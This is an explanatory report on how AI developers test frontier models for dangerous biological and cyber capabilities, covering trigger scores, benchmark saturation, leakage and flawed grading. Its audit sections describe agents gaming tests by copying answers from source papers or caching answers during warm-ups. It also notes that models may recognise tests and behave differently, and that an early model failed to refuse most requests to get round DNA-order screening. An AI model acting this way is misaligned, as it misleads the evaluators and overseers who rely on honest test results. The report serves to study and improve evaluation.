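Testers want experts to look at the most worrying answers. Suppose a program flags 400 of 2,000 answers as dangerous. Experts check 100 of the flagged answers and none of the unflagged ones, and find that 80 of the 100 really are dangerous. The developer concludes that about 320 answers are dangerous. If 5% of the 1,600 unflagged answers are dangerous too, the true number is 400, and the estimate leaves out the 80 that the program cannot detect.

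Experts can still concentrate on flagged answers, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection. If they check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers at random and weight each group by its share of all answers, the estimate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, which is correct on average. They can also choose the next case based on earlier results under the same condition. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most work on AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers, although some recent methods relax this.

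### A new model with no expensive results

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if there are expensive results for the thing being estimated. Peherstorfer and colleagues note that the budget must therefore cover at least one expensive run. One run is enough for the proof but too few for a useful margin of error.

It is tempting to measure a judge's errors on old models and apply the correction to a new one. For pass-or-fail grades, the standard correction is

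true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of correct and wrong answers, respectively, that the judge grades correctly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a set of human-labelled answers is essential for this kind of correction, and finds that the corrected judge is more precise than human grading alone only under some conditions.

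Suppose the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on old models. A new model gets half its answers right, but by unfamiliar methods, so the judge passes only 60% of the correct answers, along with the usual 30% of the wrong ones. It therefore passes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% of all answers, and the correction, which uses the old error rates, gives (0.45 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 25%. The developer would underestimate the model's success rate by half and could easily miss a dangerous capability.

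The corrected regression that held up on stronger models in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's tests avoided this problem because it used 50 real answers from each new model. When the expensive test is expert grading, a developer can usually do the same before release, since experts can grade 50 or 100 answers within days. Laboratory uplift can't be measured in that time, so any estimate of it before release is a forecast from older models. The margin of error should be based on how far past forecasts of this kind missed on newer models, not on the variance formula.

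## Setting the score that triggers the expensive test

No developer can run a laboratory trial on every new model before release, so many safety policies use two stages of testing. Every model takes a cheap proxy evaluation, and any model that scores above a trigger also takes the expensive test. The trigger has to be lower than the score at which danger begins, because the proxy may underestimate the model's capability and the next model may be ready before the expensive test is finished.

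Suppose danger begins at a proxy score of 60. Each release adds up to 10 points, and a measured score can be up to 6 points below the model's true score. Then

trigger = danger score − largest gain per release − measurement error = 60 − 10 − 6 = 44.

A model that scores just under 44 has a true score below 50, so its successor's true score is below 60. A model can therefore reach 60 only if its predecessor triggered the expensive test, which gives the developer one release cycle to run the test or prepare safeguards.

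### What moves the trigger

| Change | Calculation | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 − 10 − 6 | 44 |
| The test takes two release cycles | 60 − 20 − 6 | 34 |
| The proxy has only 50 questions | 60 − 10 − 12 | 38 |
| Better tools later add 8 points | 60 − 10 − 6 − 8 | 36 |
| Danger may begin 20 points earlier | 40 − 10 − 6 | 24 |

If the developer can finish the expensive test on the same model before releasing it, the trigger can be 54, without subtracting a release's worth of points. Finishing before release is realistic for expert red-teaming but not for a laboratory trial.

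For a model that gets half the answers right, a 190-question test has a measurement error of about 6 points at a one-sided 95% confidence level. With 50 questions, the error is nearly 12 points. Weak elicitation always lowers the score, and adding questions doesn't correct for this, so weak elicitation needs a separate allowance.

Subtracting the worst case for each uncertainty is slightly too cautious, since the worst cases rarely coincide. If releases add 5 points on average, with an upper limit of 10, combining the two margins as independent errors gives a trigger of 60 − 5 − √(5² + 6²), or about 47.

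Lowering the trigger score means running the expensive test more often. If each release scores 5 points higher than the last on average, lowering the trigger from 44 to 24 sends about four more releases to the expensive test. At the price of the Active Site trial, those extra tests would cost almost $8 million in total.

The danger score of 60 is the hardest figure to justify. Evaluators can estimate how much scores tend to rise from past releases, and the measurement error from repeated runs, but nobody has observed the score at which danger begins. Finding that score would require testing several models that give dangerous help. The best substitute is a prediction from earlier uplift trials, with its margin of error. If predicted uplift rises by 0.4 points for each benchmark point, a margin of 8 points in uplift becomes a margin of 20 points in the danger score, which is more than the other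 two allowances combined.

Setting the threshold at the expert virologists' average on VCT, about 22%, is an intuitive choice, but it would probably be at least 20 points too low for the novices and tasks in the Active Site trial. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice the experts' average, yet the trial, which used models of the same generation, ruled out a rise of more than about 7 points in novices' completion rate. The right threshold for trained virologists could be quite different, because they can make better use of the same answers.

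### How often to test, and at what levels

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how late a warning is likely to come. They put all dangers on a single scale of severity. A model has a true level y_t, and the testers' estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The probability that the tests detect nothing above a level y is

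F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

If r is constant, the chance of detecting that a model has passed a threshold y* is therefore

1 − e^(−r(y_t − y*)).

The chance of a warning is zero when the model reaches the threshold and grows only as the model moves further past it, because the tests give a lower bound on ability. Setting the trigger below the danger score compensates for this delay. If severity is measured in proxy points and r is 0.1 per point, a trigger 16 points below the danger score gives an 80% chance of a warning by the time the model reaches that score. If r is 0.2, the chance is 96%.

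Gaps between tests can also delay detection. Suppose a developer has good tests for levels up to 40 and above 60, but none in between. The developer will not detect that a model has passed a threshold at 45 until the model has passed 60, no matter how often it runs the tests. Biology has such a gap between question sets and laboratory trials. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

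Testing at intervals delays the warning further. Suppose models gain 2 points a month and the trigger score is 16 points below the dangerous level. The table shows how often the warning would come too late.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Tests every six months | Tests every three months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 39% | 28% |
| r = 0.2 | 17% | 8% |

With these figures, doubling the sensitivity of the tests helps more than doubling their frequency. Bova and colleagues' model leaves out false alarms because it assumes that an AI model always fails tests above its true level. They also acknowledge that estimating the detection rates accurately will usually be difficult.

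### The rules developers have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated proxies, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI sets in advance. Deep dives, which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, check the scalable evaluations' results. OpenAI runs the scalable evaluations on every covered model, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a deep dive.

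The trigger is therefore advisory. A high score doesn't automatically lead to a deep dive, and if all scores are below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI asks for strong elicitation, with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

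OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the two stages. It adds that some evaluations can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

Other developers have tied full tests to the amount of progress since the last one. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two thirds of the dangerous level. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold interval and also called for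 a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic has revised the policy since.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not yet reached the dangerous level but that a later version might reach it within months, and it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

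The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, between full assessments. Developers define the trigger points themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, comes closest to the calculation above. Developers who use it publish two scores for each danger. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the best estimate of how a dangerous model would score, like the 60 in the example. The "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that the danger is absent, like the 44. A developer moves to fuller tests if its model reaches the limit on any one of several cheap benchmarks, or if the model was specially trained on chemical or biological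 data. The second condition helps catch specialised models whose general ability is modest. The template leaves the limits blank, so each developer has to justify its own.

METR would repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. This kind of rule is especially useful when the score that signals danger is a guess, because it measures progress from the last model that passed the expensive test. It still relies on that test being right, and on models not becoming dangerous between one assessment and the next.

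### Training compute as the cheapest trigger

The trigger that takes the least work to measure is the amount of computation used in training, which requires no test. Developers can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

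That is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI notes that its governance framework depends on such legal thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

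Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work well. Better data and methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. If the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han's experiments imply for 2019 to 2025 continued at the same rate, then in less than four years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. Training compute is also a poor guide to how long a model can reason when someone uses it.

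Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in the same year, but only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, not to determine which safeguards those models need. This seems like the right use. A false alarm at this stage leads to nothing more than a set of cheap evaluations, while treating every model below the threshold as safe would become riskier each year.

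A single threshold works especially badly for specialised models. The US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU handles exceptions individually. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such risk.

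### GPT-6.2: 22 days from access to release

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of how much testing fits into the time before a release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026.

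SecureBio ran five sets of biology questions, two agent tasks and a refusal test, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. None of this measured what novices could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert virologists' average. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on two other question sets and one agent task. SecureBio concluded that the model showed no distinct step change in biological capability.

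The most useful finding was a fault in Astra's safeguards. One agent task involves requests for help getting round the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. The cheap tests were therefore quick enough to find a specific fault and confirm the repair, which is much easier than ruling out uplift.

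OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates biology tests for the High threshold, which covers models that help novices, from tests for the Critical threshold, which covers models that help experts with new threats or can complete the work alone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined that Astra meets High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. He doubts that Astra has reached Critical in biology but is not confident that it hasn't, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested.

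Some newer tests cannot yet act as triggers because they have no threshold. Their scores may be informative, but nobody has committed to acting on them. For example, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

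OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas with a version of Astra that had no safeguards. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. This is reassuring, but they used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. OpenAI's Critical threshold partly concerns what an expert could do, and the exercise is weaker evidence about that than readers might assume from the experts' credentials.

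### When the proxy can no longer rule danger out

In April 2025, OpenAI determined that o3 and o4-mini were below High in every category. That summer it began applying High safeguards in biology as a precaution, first to ChatGPT agent and then to GPT-5, according to the latter's system card. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still described OpenAI as "treating" its models as High in biology. The GPT-6.2 card says that the models "meet" the threshold.

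The argument for precaution is strongest when safeguards take a long time to build. METR separates the date when a developer should start building them from the date when they must work reliably, and notes that recent filters for dangerous biology and chemistry probably took months to develop. Using safeguards early also lets developers find faults and reduce needless refusals. This suggests setting a second, lower trigger for starting work on safeguards. If they take four months to build and models gain 2 points a month, the second trigger should be 36, which is 8 points below the main one.

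But safeguards burden legitimate users and cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Adopting safeguards as a precaution also weakens the developer's incentive to find out whether the danger is real. A trial can then seem like an expensive way to confirm a decision already made, and the developer may never learn that its trigger was far too low. Competition adds pressure to weaken safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, though only under conditions that include announcing the change publicly.

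Precaution makes sense at the High level, where the response is to add safeguards before release. It is much harder to sustain at Critical, because the 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A developer facing a halt has good reason to gather better evidence first, as OpenAI did when it expanded its cyber tests of Astra in August 2026.

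### Regular trials between releases

METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, so the trials wouldn't have to wait for a score to trigger them. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than finding money.

Each trial would also improve the estimate of where danger begins. If models that score 50 produce no worrying uplift, the developer has some evidence that the danger score is above 50, at least for similar models, users and tasks. If they do, the estimate of 60 was too high, and the developer has to lower the trigger.

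The proposal has a built-in delay. If a trial starts every six months and reports three months later, the result for a model released just after one trial starts might not arrive for nine months, during which newer models might gain another 18 points. METR suggests that, if decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out.

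METR therefore limits the proposal to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. If a trial finds that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them, much as a regulator can withdraw a drug after a failed confirmatory trial, but they cannot undo help the model has already given. METR thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. It would not rely on this approach when the developer cannot withdraw the model, when the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or when the next trial is too far away.

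## How a proxy that once worked stops working

A trigger score is based on evidence about what scores meant for older models, which used older tools and had not been trained on the benchmark's questions. The models, tools and training data can all change while the benchmark keeps producing plausible scores. Some of these changes make models look more dangerous than they are and others make them look safer, so no single correction works for all of them.

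### Saturation

A proxy benchmark can rule out a dangerous capability only in models that score below the cut-off. Once every new model outscores the experts, the benchmark can no longer rule out the capability in any of them.

In biology, models sometimes reach that point before the benchmark comes out. SecureBio published VCT in April 2025, but according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median expert virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. *ABC-Bench* (2026) introduced three agent tasks in biology, and every model tested already beat the median expert. On the older WMDP, even a small model can beat experts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion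 parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 73.5% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 60.5% for experts.

Cyber benchmarks have also become saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from 2024.

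Saturated benchmarks helped mislead some people into arguing that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Scores on many of the benchmarks were already near the maximum, and the Mythos Preview results they had came from an early version. When Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

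The ceiling can also be well below 100%. Only an estimated 60% to 70% of the software flaws in one newer benchmark permit the attack that the test requires, according to its developers. A model that scores 60% therefore has almost no room to improve, although the score suggests it has plenty.

A benchmark can stop being useful for ruling out dangerous capability long before models reach its maximum score. The best models score about 60% on VCT, so it still separates strong models from weak ones, but they are far above the experts' 22%. The Active Site trial suggests that the cut-off for novices could be higher, but only up to about 44%, the best score in the generation of models it tested.

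Developers then have to fall back on judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its automated AI research tasks no longer provided evidence that its models were below the dangerous level, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it had passed the top human thresholds on all of them. It relied instead on trends in overall progress, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective.

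An early sign of saturation is that the differences between leading models become smaller than the measurement error. When the proxy is used to rule out a dangerous capability, an early sign is that ordinary models, not just the best one, pass the cut-off. The developer should have a harder test ready by then, and can build part of it from the old one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of hard ones still separates models.

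Records of how models solved the easy questions may also be useful. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from AISI and elsewhere had an AI judge compare pairs of correct solutions, then used its verdicts to predict how well each model would do on harder questions. The mean squared error was 5.3 times smaller (and the typical error about 2.3 times smaller) than if they had assumed that each new model was as good as the average older one. But when they calibrated the method on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, it was no more accurate than the simple assumption in four of ten periods. The method therefore seems useful for comparing similar models but unsafe for ruling out a capability in a new kind of model.

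### Leakage and Goodhart's law

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may recall answers instead of working them out. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that it had trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, as well as the public training questions. Anthropic replaced the scores on the public questions with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on, without which it would have had no sound score to report.

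The clearest sign of a leak is that a model does better on public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a test in which Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did markedly worse on the new problems, while some frontier models did about equally well on both. Software that looks for leaks directly is less conclusive, because no method detects every kind of leak and rewording a question can defeat the simpler methods.

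Leaked questions raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, so the immediate result is a false alarm, but they can also cause evaluators to miss a dangerous model later. Suppose models that score 50 raise novices' success rate by 10 points. Another model has seen the questions and scores 70, but in a trial it also adds only 10 points. An analyst who doesn't know about the leak will conclude that a score of 70 is compatible with modest uplift, and may clear a model that scored 70 without having seen the questions.

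Deliberately selecting for a score causes a broader problem known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This can happen statistically, without bad intentions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true score of 50, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 44.4 on average. Any one version has only a 2% chance of scoring below a trigger of 44, but there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 will. A developer who releases the lowest-scoring version has mostly selected a lucky measurement. Retesting that version removes the bias. Anthropic avoids the problem by reporting the highest score from several versions, which errs on the side of caution.

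The incentive form of Goodhart's law is about what people do once a score has consequences. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can save a developer months of work on safeguards. As Ho and Berg point out, WMDP is partly meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. A developer could keep applying such methods until the WMDP score fell below the cut-off. Retesting would confirm the low score, because the model has lost those answers. But the model could still look them up, so changing the measurement would not change the outcome, as with HDL.

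This kind of optimisation shows up as a drop in the targeted score while scores on related tests stay the same. The remedy is to base the decision on a test that the developer has not trained against or used to choose between model versions.

### Flawed scoring

A test can have a flaw that lets an agent get a high score without the skill the test is meant to measure. The flaw may do no harm for a long time, until a model is capable enough to find it.

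Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 recorded attempts on 15 agent benchmarks. An AI judge checked whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader credited the result. In one benchmark, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission. In a test of program speed, an agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the timed part measured only how long it took to look them up.

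Frontier Science, a set of research questions, was the worst affected. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494, but 331 of those passes were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its answer. Counting those passes as failures would cut the pass rate from 51% to 17%, although some of the agents might have solved the problem anyway. On most of the other benchmarks, the judge found shortcuts in fewer than one in ten attempts, and on several it found none. It probably missed some, since it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying in a check against human labels.

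Whether copying invalidates a score depends on what the score is meant to show. A high score that a model got by copying from a paper is still evidence that it could help a novice create a known threat, because finding and applying the right paper is part of that danger. The score is only weak evidence about new threats, where there is no paper to copy.

Graders can also reject good answers. Anthropic plans to retire a test on the safety screening of DNA orders because its automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Rejecting valid approaches is the more serious error when the test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, because it lowers a capable model's score.

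Sometimes the fault is in the formula that turns answers into a score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examined R-Judge, in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

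F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

When 52.7% of records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 also had a rank correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, compared with only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless. F1 scores could therefore rise mainly because models know more.

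Another of the audited benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of 18 models, had the best safety score. If it got that score partly by failing, a stronger model that is just as willing to help with harm will score worse, and the score will no longer relate to willingness as it did before.

Simple checks would catch many of these faults. Testers can submit an empty answer, or the same answer to every question, and see what it scores. They can also read a sample of successful attempts, remove any shortcuts they find and rerun the test. For scores that mix several abilities, the research institute Ai2 has a tool that analyses results question by question. On one safety benchmark, the harmful requests were associated more with safety and the harmless ones more with general reasoning. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit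 whenever the tasks, agents, surrounding software or scoring change.

### Changed elicitation

A proxy can also go out of date because people learn to get more out of the same model. One of Anthropic's AI research tasks is to make a piece of code run as fast as possible, and Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard agent software, less than the 252-fold that the older Opus 4.5 had reached. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. A tester who used only the standard software would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 could not reach the 200-fold mark.

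A fixed allowance for better tools isn't enough, because newer models may gain more from them. On a biological design task, Anthropic gave models eight graded reports from earlier attempts, 24 hours instead of two, and twice as many tokens. Three earlier models gained little or did worse on one of the measures, predictions for the full set of test cases, but Claude Mythos 5.1 improved. Each model made only eight attempts, so the difference is uncertain. Still, an allowance based on the earlier models would have been too small for the new one. Teams of agents could widen the gap if the proxy still tests one agent at a time.

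Refusals can hide ability in a similar way. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, so its score would be below 10% if refusals counted as wrong answers. On the questions it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5. Those questions may have been easier, but the low overall score would still not be evidence of low ability. As developers add safeguards, such scores can fall even while the underlying models improve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes low scores weaker evidence of low ability.

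A growing gap between scores under the standard settings and scores under the best available ones is a sign that the standard elicitation is outdated. Testers can measure this gap by running a sample of questions under both settings for each new model. Standard settings, such as AISI's fixed token limit, are useful for comparing models over time, but a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability should use the best settings, with refusals removed as far as possible.

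### A monitoring routine

Some of the questions should be private from the start. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), for example, includes two published example tasks and keeps the full set of 107 under restricted access. If half the questions are public and half are private, testers can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the two halves. If each half has 200 questions and the model gets about 60% right, the gap has to be about 10 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testers should first compare the halves on models that predate the public questions, in case one half is harder.

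Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and a developer that hosts its own model can see every question that testers send to it. An independent organisation could hold the questions, require developers not to keep them, and publish each batch when retiring it.

Testers should run an old benchmark and its replacement on the same models. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it updated its version of VCT to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but the average score across the models hardly changed and would have hidden them.

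The period when models take both tests has to begin before the old benchmark saturates. Models that all score 95% on the old test may score anywhere from 30% to 70% on the new one, so their scores are almost no help in matching the two scales.

A new benchmark also doesn't inherit the old one's validation. If the old benchmark correlates at 0.9 with uplift and the new one correlates at 0.9 with the old one, the new benchmark's correlation with uplift could be as low as

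0.9 × 0.9 − √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)] = 0.62.

After a second replacement of the same quality, it could be as low as 0.22. The expensive test therefore has to be repeated with the new benchmark, for example in the six-monthly trials that METR proposes. Testers should record a predicted result and its margin of error before each trial. A result outside the margin is a warning, and so is a series of smaller errors in the same direction. If the predictions were sound, five independent results in a row would all be higher than predicted only about 3% of the time. Collecting five laboratory results could take years, but five results from cyber ranges might take only a few months.

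Finally, every validation should have an expiry date. The developer should write it down when the validation is new, along with the events that, besides a failed prediction, would end it sooner:

- a model scores higher than any model in the validation;
- a new training method or way of running models appears, as reasoning models did in late 2024;
- the questions leak, or someone finds a serious flaw in the scoring.

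A fixed expiry date for a validation would often come too late on its own. If the strongest model in the validation scored 50 on the proxy and models gain 2 points a month, a model released three months later would score about 56, outside the range that anyone has checked. After a validation expires, a high proxy score is still a good reason to run the expensive test, but evaluators should not clear a model because of a low score until someone has rechecked the relation between the proxy and the expensive test.
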